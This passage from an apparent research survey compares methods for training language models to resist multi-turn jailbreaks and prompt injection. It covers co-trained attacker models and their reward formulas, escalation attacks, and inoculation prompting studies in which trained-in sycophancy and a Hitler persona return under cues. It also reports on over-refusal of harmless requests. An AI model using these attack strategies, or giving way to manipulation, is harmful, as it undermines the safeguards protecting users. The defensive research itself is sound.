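Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the model's probabilities before and after the update, $R(e)$ and $R(e')$ are the scores of the two endings, and $\eta$ sets how far the update can move these probabilities. The first bracket resembles the margin in DPO, but standard DPO widens the margin for every pair, while this method aims for a margin proportional to the difference in scores. If two replies lead to equally good endings, the target leaves the model's preference between them unchanged.

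The sampled endings are noisy. With one continuation for each tutoring reply, the endings would tie 42% of the time, and the paragraph would look like the better choice another 4% of the time. Using many examples can average out this noise. The reward also has to include helpfulness, as Guo and colleagues' does, because refusing the pupil's first question would prevent the essay too.

One argument against training only on the last turn is that the model practises on conversations containing its old replies, but in use it faces conversations shaped by its new ones. Looking ahead to later turns takes a little more computation. One method that does this used 2,158 tokens, about 20% more than the 1,792 used by last-turn training.

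Guo and colleagues trained two models in three rounds. Each round used 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and they retrained the attacker between rounds. The final attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original Zephyr-7B and 23.5% against the trained one. For Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. The trained Zephyr-7B also better resisted attacks not used in its training. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of Jiang and colleagues' attack fell from 57.5% to 19.5%.

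### Rewarding a decision instead of a reply

At every turn, ShallowDefend makes the model briefly assess what the user wants, write a label for complying or refusing, and then answer. The label comes early in each response, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect, even if that response comes late in the conversation.

The reward depends only on the last turn. The model earns 1 if its label on that turn matches the conversation's known type and an actual reply follows, and 0 otherwise. A simple program can check this, so training needs no judge model. Ma and colleagues require a reply because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. They also limit the length of each reply because, without a limit, the model learned to write long answers to the easy early requests until it had no room left for the difficult last one.

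The training algorithm generates 16 attempts at the same conversation and learns from the differences between their rewards. If the model makes the same decision in all 16, it learns nothing from that conversation, which is one reason to include weaker attacks.

Rewarding a model for choosing the right label, "refuse" or "comply", works only if its reply follows the label. Ma and colleagues tested this on 104 final attack messages by writing the label themselves. Even untrained models gave a safe reply every time after "refuse". After "comply", untrained models gave many harmful replies but trained models remained much safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the labels. Removing the decision step did more damage than any other change they tried. Against human-written attacks, a model trained without that step did worse than the original model, even though it still assessed the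 user's intent.

They also tried spreading the final reward over all the turns. The model became less safe and refused less, perhaps because the reward also reinforced the helpful replies that led up to an attack. This is compatible with MUSE-D, where training on middle turns helped, because Yan and colleagues selected particular risky turns and supplied a safer reply for each instead of treating every turn alike.

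### The same data with different training signals

Published success rates for these defences come from different attacks, models and judges, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using each method to train two models on the same attack and ordinary conversations. The attack success rates below are calculated from the share of safe replies they report. The averages cover five sets of attacks, one of them written by people.

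| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, human-written | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.0% | 53.9% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.1% | 44.9% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Standard DPO | 30.6% | 53.3% | 19.8% | 46.4% |
| MUSE-D | 32.8% | 54.7% | 14.3% | 38.5% |
| MTSA | 30.8% | 52.9% | 15.2% | 29.1% |
| ShallowDefend prompt without training | 33.7% | 55.7% | 28.2% | 53.1% |
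| ShallowDefend | 9.6% | 41.5% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| ShallowDefend with a judge model | 7.1% | 28.9% | 12.4% | 36.9% |

In the last row, a separate model judged the final reply, and the defender could also redirect the user to something safe. X-Boundary, which changes a model's internal representations, averaged 13.7% on Llama and 35.4% on Qwen.

ShallowDefend has the lowest averages, and its prompt accounts for only part of the improvement. The ranking of the older methods depends on the model. Supervised fine-tuning did better than DPO on Llama but worse on Qwen, and MUSE-D and MTSA improved on standard DPO only on Qwen. These results give no general reason to prefer training on preference pairs over plain examples, or to expect that assigning credit to middle turns will help every model.

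The comparison probably favors ShallowDefend somewhat. Its developers ran the comparison, and they adjusted four of the rival methods for Qwen but used the published settings for Llama, where ShallowDefend's lead over most of those methods was larger. MTSA also went without its retrained attacker, because every method used the same recorded conversations. On human-written attacks against Qwen, ShallowDefend's lead over MTSA was within the margin of error. ShallowDefend also increased over-refusal on both models.

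The version of ShallowDefend without a judge reduced the success rate of automated attacks on Llama to 3.4% or less on each set, but 41.5% of the human-written attacks still worked.

### Giving the same answer with and without pressure

Consistency training takes the desired reply from the model itself. Irpan and colleagues start with a plain request and a second version that adds something to sway the model, such as a user's preferred answer or a jailbreak. The model answers the plain version, and they then train it to give that answer to the other one. If $p$ is the plain prompt, $p'$ the version with pressure and $\pi_0$ the model before training, the loss is

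$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid p'),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid p)$$

This method suits gradual manipulation because the model already responds well to a direct request. Nobody has to write the right reply, and the training data stay current when the model or its rules change.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another made up of human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The model also refused harmless requests more often. A variant that matches the model's internal activity instead of its words reduced the two attack success rates only to 52.2% and 24.0%.

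The gains on sycophancy were smaller. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the open model Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after. Gemini's rate rose from 86.0% to 89.2%.

Consistency training can only extend good behaviour the model already has. If the model answers the plain request harmfully, the method trains it to answer harmfully under pressure too, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data. In the training examples for factual questions, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so the model could also learn to ignore valid corrections, as it can with resist-only DPO.

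Irpan and colleagues tested their method on single prompts. To extend it to long conversations, researchers would have to do more than replay them. The last message of an escalation attack often makes no sense alone, so they would have to restate the full request before the model could answer it directly. They would also have to decide which earlier turns to ignore. In the tutoring example, the model should consider the pupil's chosen argument when giving feedback on a draft, but it should not treat the paragraph it has already written as a reason to write the rest.

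### Attacks that do not respond

The main weakness in most of this evidence is that the test attacks follow a script. Researchers write the user's messages in advance and send them regardless of the trained model's replies. If the tutoring model declines to write the opening paragraph, the script still asks for the rest of the essay in the same style, although there is no paragraph to match. A real pupil would notice the refusal and try something else. A scripted attack can therefore fail because the conversation no longer matches the script, even if a small change to the next message would have made it succeed.

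Ma and colleagues replay the user's messages but let the model write its own replies, and they acknowledge that attackers who adapt remain an open problem. Jiang and colleagues supply the whole conversation except the final reply, which the tested model writes, so their test cannot show whether the model would have stopped earlier. Guo and colleagues' attacker responds to the model, but they describe the benchmarks they used alongside it as static. Yan and colleagues' attacker also responds to the model, but the models they tested against it had been trained on conversations from the same attacker.

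Rahman and colleagues' results show that testing a model on a familiar attack can be misleading. After Llama-3-8B was trained on SafeMTData, ActorAttack succeeded against it only 21.4% of the time, but X-Teaming, which changes its messages when the model resists, succeeded 91.8% of the time. X-Teaming had succeeded 85.5% of the time against the original model, so the training gave no measurable protection against that attack.

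The two attacks differ in more than adaptation. X-Teaming was also new to the trained model and could try several plans for each goal. On a smaller set of goals, it succeeded 70.7% of the time with ten plans and no rewriting. Allowing one rewrite of each unsuccessful message raised the rate to 92.7%, but the extra attempts could have helped even if the attacker had ignored the model's replies. With 40 plans and no rewriting, the rate reached 97.6%. A fair test would run the attacker from scratch against the model before and after training, with the same number of attempts each time.

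## What does training against an attacker that adapts add?

A model learns from a recorded attack only while that attack still works on it. After enough training, the model resists nearly all the recordings and stops learning from them, although slightly different versions might still succeed. If it has learned to refuse because of the recordings' style rather than the requests in them, more training on the same set will not correct the mistake.

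Co-training replaces the recordings with a second model, the attacker, which is trained alongside the defender. Once the defender resists one approach, the attacker no longer earns reward for it and has to find another. In the min-max formula for adversarial training, the attacker searches for the manipulation that most damages the current defender, whereas a recorded set contains manipulations that damaged an earlier one. Guo and colleagues used a slow version of this in MTSA, retraining the attacker between its three rounds. Newer methods switch between the two models every few steps or update both together.

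### One round of co-training

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a co-training method called AdvGRPO. The invented tutoring model, which may coach pupils but must not write their graded essays, can serve as an example of the defender.

The attacker moves first. It receives an objective $o$, here a finished essay, and an instruction $s$ that describes a general strategy. It writes message $p_k$ in view of the conversation so far, $c_k$, and the defender answers with $r_k$:

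$$p_k\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid s,o,c_k),\qquad r_k\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid c_k,p_k)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is sampled from", $\pi_A$ is the attacker's probability distribution over text, and $\pi_D$ is the defender's. Only the attacker sees $o$ and $s$. A single-turn attack ends after $p_1$ and $r_1$.

A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then rates the reply from 0 to 10 on how far it serves the objective ($a$), how harmful it is ($h$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack score is

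$$S_{\mathrm{att}}=\frac{a\,(h+d)}{200}$$

Because $a$ multiplies the rest, a reply that ignores the objective scores 0 however long it is. A finished essay rated 10 on all three scales scores 1, and a refusal scores 0. A detailed outline rated 4, 2 and 8 scores 0.2. The attacker also earns a smaller reward for the quality of its own message. This reward falls to 0 if the message abandons the objective. Without this reward, the attacker could drift toward easier goals.

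The defender earns $1-S_{\mathrm{att}}$ on attacks, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on them. Half of the defender's practice therefore consists of ordinary requests, for which it earns a helpfulness score $S_{\mathrm{help}}=a\,d/100$. A refusal of an ordinary request scores 0. The defender's goal is

$$\max_{\pi_D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\mathrm{adv}}}\left[1-S_{\mathrm{att}}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\mathrm{ben}}}\left[S_{\mathrm{help}}\right]$$

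where $D_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the collection of harmful objectives and $D_{\mathrm{ben}}$ the collection of ordinary requests.

To turn rewards into updates, the method runs each objective several times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns $R_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attempt's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts to get an essay out of the tutor end in one essay, two refusals and one outline. The defender's rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the advantages are about −1.70, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.24. If all four attempts end in refusals, every advantage is 0 and the defender learns nothing from them. A recorded attack stops being useful in the same way.

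When a model has more than one kind of reward, as the attacker does, the researchers normalise each kind separately before adding them. Otherwise the kind that varies less would have little influence. For each token $t$ of a reply, training then increases

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,0.8,1.2)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. Tokens from better-than-average attempts become more probable and the others less so. The clipping removes any gain from changing a probability by more than 20% in one update, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

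The researchers first train the attacker alone. Without this head start, the defender wins too easily, because refusing clumsy attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They then alternate between training the attacker for ten steps with the defender frozen and training the defender for ten steps with the attacker frozen, for up to 500 steps.

These rewards have two weaknesses for a model like the tutor. First, no reply to an attack can earn more than a flat refusal does, and the outline earned less even though coaching is the tutor's job. Second, every harmful request comes from the attacker while ordinary requests keep their original wording, so the defender could learn to refuse anything that reads like the attacker's writing. Other co-training methods reduce this risk by having the attacker also rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious, and by rewarding the attacker when the defender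 refuses one.

### Four methods on the same defender

The first of these methods is Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). A single model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The paper proves that if unsafe replies get negative rewards and refusals get 0, the defender's reward is at least 0 for every possible prompt at the game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

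The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. No single prompt can give it a negative reward either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. But the proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge accepts the response. A model that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They also use separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that writes harmful attacks on demand is itself unsafe. Their judge picks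 the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. When the defender is attacked, the judge favors replies that offer safe, related information over flat refusals.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) likewise train two models. Before training the models together, they fine-tune the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, including the reasoning behind each rewrite.

Researchers have tested all four methods on the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, but with different judges. The table gives each result next to the untrained model's result under the same judge. WildJailbreak contains both attacks and harmless requests written to look like attacks, and XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

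| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| Self-RedTeam, AdvGame's judge | 69.6% → 41.1% | 100.0% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, MAGIC's judge | 70.1% → 44.2% | 99.2% → 98.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% |
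| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues copy AdvGame's and Self-RedTeam's results from the AdvGame paper and compare them with their own measurement of the untrained model, which used a different judge. Under AdvGame's own judge, the share of XSTest requests answered fell by about one percentage point, from 82.4% for the untrained model to 81.2% after AdvGame training. Bullwinkel and colleagues show a much larger fall for AdvGame, from 95.6% to 81.2%, because they take the first figure from their own judge and the second from AdvGame's. In the same comparison, AdvGRPO falls only to 93.6%. The choice of judge also affects the two Self-RedTeam rows, which come from the same released model. It gained 0.4 points on XSTest under one judge and lost 3.6 under the other.

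AdvGame has the strongest results overall. Its defender also distinguishes harmful from benign requests better than Self-RedTeam's. On WildJailbreak, with AdvGame's judge, $d'$ is about 2.96 for AdvGame and 2.37 for Self-RedTeam, so AdvGame's lower attack success does not come only from refusing more.

AdvGRPO had the largest drop in compliance with harmless requests that look like attacks, at 10.4 points. Its defender may have partly learned to refuse the attacker's style, but the attacker's strength probably matters too, since a defender trained against a smaller attacker lost only 3.6 points. AdvGRPO's main results come from single training runs. In a separate experiment with three runs of the full method, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

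### How much comes from the attacker's learning?

Unlike a defender trained on recorded attacks, a co-trained defender faces an attacker that learns. It also sees newly written attacks throughout training, and its developers may have improved the training method in other ways. Two of the research teams tested what happens when the attacker stops learning.

Paulus and colleagues trained one attacker only to produce text in the right format, so it kept writing new attacks but did not get better at them. After the defender was trained against this attacker, 16.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 8.5% under the full method and 69.6% before training. Training against an attacker that did not improve gave 53 of the 61 percentage points of improvement. On HarmBench, another set of attacks, the difference between the two methods was negligible (5.1% compared with 4.7%).

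Other design choices mattered more. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them. It was 49.5% when the practice text came from the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions. Using the running average makes training steadier.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for MAGIC. In one version, the attacker stayed fixed after its initial fine-tuning. In another, there was no attacker, and the defender trained on unmodified harmful requests. The values of $d'$ are calculated from the two WildJailbreak columns.

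| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered | $d'$ | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 1.88 | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 1.13 | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 2.52 | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 2.70 | 94.5% |

Training without an attacker made the model worse at telling attacks from harmless requests that resemble them, and it refused about half of the harmless ones. Training against a frozen attacker corrected most of this. Letting the attacker learn made the model more helpful but also somewhat easier to attack, so the main change on WildJailbreak was in response bias, the model's overall tendency to refuse. $d'$, which measures how well the model separates attacks from harmless requests, also rose further, from 2.52 to 2.70, but this increase is based on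 only 250 harmless requests and could be chance.

The benefit to compliance probably comes from the harmless requests. MAGIC rewards its attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so as the attacker learns, it supplies harder examples of requests the defender should grant. Using a learning attacker lowered attack success in AdvGame but raised it in MAGIC. Together, the two experiments suggest that most of the resistance comes from practice on newly written attacks, and that the attacker's improvement contributes less, and less consistently.

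### Adaptive attacks and conversations

Most tests of training on recorded attacks used scripts that ignored the defender's replies. The evidence for co-training is better in this respect because Paulus and colleagues tested their trained defenders directly against PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a model keeps rewriting an attack in response to the target's replies. AdvGame training reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. The attacks succeeded much more often against Self-RedTeam's defender, at 37.2% for PAIR and 40.3% for TAP.

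These methods also succeeded less often against MAGIC's defender, but the most effective one tested, AutoDAN-Turbo, still worked 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

PAIR and TAP search for a single message that works, and none of the four methods did much to train its defender against escalation attacks. The AdvGRPO team did train multi-turn attackers, and the larger one succeeded on 90–91% of goals against GPT-4.1, compared with about 79% for its single-turn counterpart. But they trained all the defenders they report against single-turn attackers only and tested them on single prompts, so the results don't show whether AdvGRPO helps a model resist escalation.

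Training a defender against the multi-turn attackers would raise the credit assignment problem again, this time for the attacker, because AdvGRPO scores each turn separately. A harmless opening question scores almost nothing on $S_{\mathrm{att}}$, even if it makes success possible three turns later. Only the smaller reward for message quality, which considers how the messages escalate, favours a gradual start. The attacker might therefore learn to escalate too quickly, and the defender would then train mainly against rushed attempts.

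MAGIC calls its framework multi-turn, but in the training procedure it describes, the attacker rewrites a request once and the defender answers once. The paper extends the framework to conversations by changing the attacker's instructions so that it can take earlier replies into account, without further fine-tuning on conversations.

MAGIC also tested its defender against X-Teaming, an attack that uses several models to plan and revise a conversation. At least one of ten strategies worked for 94.9% of goals against the original model and 85.4% after MAGIC training. The success rate of individual attack prompts fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. Both drops are much smaller than the one on WildJailbreak's single prompts, where the rate fell from 70.1% to 19.8%. Resistance to single messages seems to carry over only weakly to conversations.

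### GPT-Red

The largest published co-training experiment is *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained an attacker with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its production models. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which text from a user or an outside source is meant to override instructions with higher authority. For example, a web page might contain a hidden order to send the user's files elsewhere.

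In each round, the attacker receives a goal, a defender and a place where it may insert text, such as an email or one search result. It can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, for instance by editing something a real attacker could not reach. The attacker earns reward if a valid attack succeeds. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so a defender that stopped work at the first suspicious email would lose reward.

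GPT-Red's training also included conversations in which the attacker seeks forbidden help. In some of them, it can steer the discussion over several turns before making the harmful request, which closely resembles an escalation attack. A judge scores how close the defender's reply is to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender lowers it by refusing or giving a safe form of help. Attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations receive no reward.

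OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios that differed from those in training, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Wallace and colleagues' smaller controlled experiments on direct prompt injection support the AdvGame result. They found that defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could also test its drafts.

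OpenAI first trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against defenders other than GPT-5.6. It then added a large number of GPT-Red's prompt injections to the training of GPT-5.6, the production model.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red. GPT-Red also wrote the attacks the model trained on, so the rate is weaker evidence of how the model would handle other attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89%, depending on the set, of the indirect injections that researchers had kept out of training because they were especially strong or came from unfamiliar settings. It resisted every attack in a collection written by human testers, though the grader wrongly counted one as successful.

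The over-refusal results are much less detailed. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no figures. According to the announcement, targeted tests found normal capabilities unaffected, and the model became more robust without refusing legitimate requests by default. That may well be right, since the defender's reward depends on finishing its task, but without numbers nobody outside the company can compare these side effects with those of AdvGame or MAGIC.

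The published robustness results for GPT-5.6 mainly concern prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on requests for forbidden content. Success against injections may not extend to gradual manipulation, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page, which has no authority over it, whereas gradual manipulation comes from the user, whose requests it should usually follow. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same generation, gave way to the persistent user in *SPINE* on most questions. If Terra had the same training against GPT-Red's attacks, that training did not prevent this.

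### When the attacker keeps repeating itself

An attacker that finds one reliable approach gains little by looking for another. In AdvGRPO, the attacker came to wrap almost every request in a similar fictional story. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to how the method compares attempts within a group. The approach that works most often gets the highest advantage and becomes more probable, so the attacker gradually stops trying alternatives and training can't reward them.

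The defender then practises against a narrow set of attacks, much as it would with recorded attacks. This may explain why AdvGRPO's defender did comparatively poorly on jailbreaks written in a different style, which still succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%. The researchers stopped training once the attacker's success had levelled off, because further training risked overfitting the defender to the attacker's few remaining strategies.

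When the researchers rewarded the attacker for higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, its attacks varied more on the surface but relied on much the same idea. Their success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second technique, which balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, left variety almost unchanged.

An attacker learns more varied attacks when the defender also changes during training. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained by self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender settled into a few themes. OpenAI's researchers saw attacks narrow in a similar way when they used a single defender in self-play. With many defenders that resist different attacks, the attacker has to find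 each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders, the attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, combine co-training and several defenders with a direct penalty for repetition. They compare each new attack with earlier successful ones in wording and meaning. For a similarity of $x$, the penalty is

$$e^{kx}-1,\qquad k=\ln(11/6)$$

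before weighting. It rises faster as attacks become more alike, from 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.83 at a similarity of 1. To see which part helped, they removed the co-training, the penalty or both. Variety in the table runs from 0, when the attacks are practically identical, to 1, and the last two columns give attack success rates against two other models.

| Attacker training | Variety | Nemotron Nano 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
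|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Co-training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Co-training preserved far more variety than the penalty did. The attacker with almost no variety was the most successful against the weaker model but nearly useless against the stronger one, so a high success rate against one target is weak evidence that an attacker will be useful for training. But even the most varied attacker rarely succeeded against Llama. The experiment also measured only the attackers, so it does not show that their variety produced more robust defenders.

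Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead of new wording, giving it several different starting instructions, and adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training. For gradual manipulation, a measure of novelty would have to cover whole conversations, because two escalation attacks can follow the same sequence of steps in almost entirely different words. A penalty that compares individual messages would count them as different.

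## Do other methods called inoculation or vaccination do the same thing?

Training on recorded attacks and co-training both reward a model for responding well to manipulation. Other methods called inoculation or vaccination mostly address a different problem. A developer may have training replies that teach something useful along with something bad, such as correct arithmetic along with flattery, and want the model to learn only the useful part. Three of the four such methods compared here deal with this by training the model on the bad replies, while the fourth, model immunization, supplies a good reply to bad input.

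| Method | Added during training | Replies the model learns from | Removed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation-style training | Manipulation attempts | Resist the attempt | Nothing |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction asking for the bad behaviour | Show the bad behaviour | The instruction |
| Inoculation adapters | Extra weights that produce the bad behaviour | Show the bad behaviour | The extra weights |
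| Preventative steering | A push in the model's internal activity toward the bad behaviour | Show the bad behaviour | The push |
| Model immunization | False claims | Correct the claim | Nothing |

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) each described inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

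In one of Wichers and colleagues' training examples, a user asks whether the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32. The reply praises the user and says the answer is right before checking it. The user is right in all 1,000 examples, so a model can learn from them how to find common divisors, but it can also learn that users who propose an answer are right, which would make it sycophantic.

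To prevent this, the researchers add a sentence such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to every training prompt and leave the replies unchanged. Because the prompt now asks for agreement, training does less to make the model more agreeable in general. After training, they leave the sentence out and test whether the model still agrees with users who are wrong.

Wichers and colleagues sketch the effect mathematically. Let $T_0$ be how often the original model shows the bad behaviour with an ordinary prompt, $T_s$ how often it does so when instructed to, and $T^*$ how often the training replies show it. After inoculated training, the rate with an ordinary prompt should be about

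$$T_0+k\,(T^*-T_s)$$

where $k$ measures how far learning under the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose the rates are 20% ordinarily, 90% under the instruction and 100% in the training replies, and $k$ is 1. Training then raises the ordinary rate only to 30%, because the instruction had already produced most of the behaviour. A weak instruction with $T_s$ at 40% would leave it at 80%. The sketch fits the finding that instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model usually protected better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions at all.

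Tan, Woodruff and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. They trained a model on Spanish replies in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented association worked only if they had first trained the model on that association.

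Inoculation prompting is almost the reverse of practising resistance. None of the training replies show the model correcting a user, and the purpose is to stop the model from getting worse. A model that already gave way to persistent users learns nothing from it about how to answer them.

### Sycophancy and toxicity

Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the divisor examples and measured how often it confirmed a wrong answer. Most instructions that said the user was right, or told the model to behave as if the user were right, reduced sycophancy on divisor problems and on other tasks. They usually lowered accuracy slightly on the divisor problems. The results were very sensitive to wording, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the example sentence removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise users less, but it still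 agreed with wrong answers. Developers therefore need to know which specific behaviour they want to suppress.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) repeated the sycophancy test with Qwen2.5-7B and different data. A judge model scored sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score was 94.1 after training without protection and averaged 5.6 with one fixed inoculation prompt throughout, but it was 41.1 when they drew one of three prompts at random for each example. A fixed prompt may work better partly because the model ties sycophancy to particular wording, which would also make the behaviour easier to bring back.

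To test inoculation against toxicity, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They chose replies that were both persuasive and abusive, averaging 5.82 out of 10 for persuasiveness and 0.362 out of 1 for harassment. Four of five inoculation prompts lowered harassment more than adding a safety instruction only after training. Requests for very mean replies worked better than milder requests. Persuasiveness rose slightly, though the judge may have rated polite replies as more persuasive.

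### How the behaviour comes back

The model still learns to behave badly when it receives the instruction, and similar prompts can trigger the same behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using data that causes emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that lead it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of replies to such questions. Inoculation reduced the rate to almost zero in most training runs. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. In some runs, the model also adopted the persona when the prompt told it *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

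Training a model on replies it had written itself under the inoculation prompt made misaligned answers less frequent but did not eliminate them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, then asked it unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt present. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the lies and 11.6% if it had written them itself.

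Resemblance in wording only partly explains which prompts bring the behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt. The versions gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. They then tried many other prompts and compared the model's internal state under each with its state during training. Similarity between these states predicted the rate of misaligned answers with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. This correlation does not prove that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

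A manipulative user can give such a cue, sometimes without knowing about the training. In the divisor example, the added sentence treats the user's answer as correct, which is also what a persistent user would claim. When Wichers and colleagues included that sentence at test time, the protection disappeared, and models trained with and without inoculation did not differ significantly in sycophancy. Across all their experiments, inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to follow requests for the bad behaviour.

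Gradual manipulation could be harder to guard against than a single cue. Dubiński and colleagues mostly tested separate questions with fixed prompts, as did Kwon and colleagues. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns in escalation attacks change a model's internal state. A conversation might therefore bring a model close to its state during training even if no message resembles the inoculation prompt. Testing this would require measuring both the model's internal state and its behaviour as the conversation proceeds.

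One possible remedy is a cue that ordinary users would never write. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. Before post-training, they trained the model on documents describing AI systems that behaved badly only in a context marked by that token. They then trained it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that received the same prompts but not the documents. But prompts similar to those used in training increased misalignment even without the token, and ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better.

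### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights like the ones QLoRA adjusts. They first train an adapter on examples that show only the bad behaviour. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, there is less pressure on the second to learn it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

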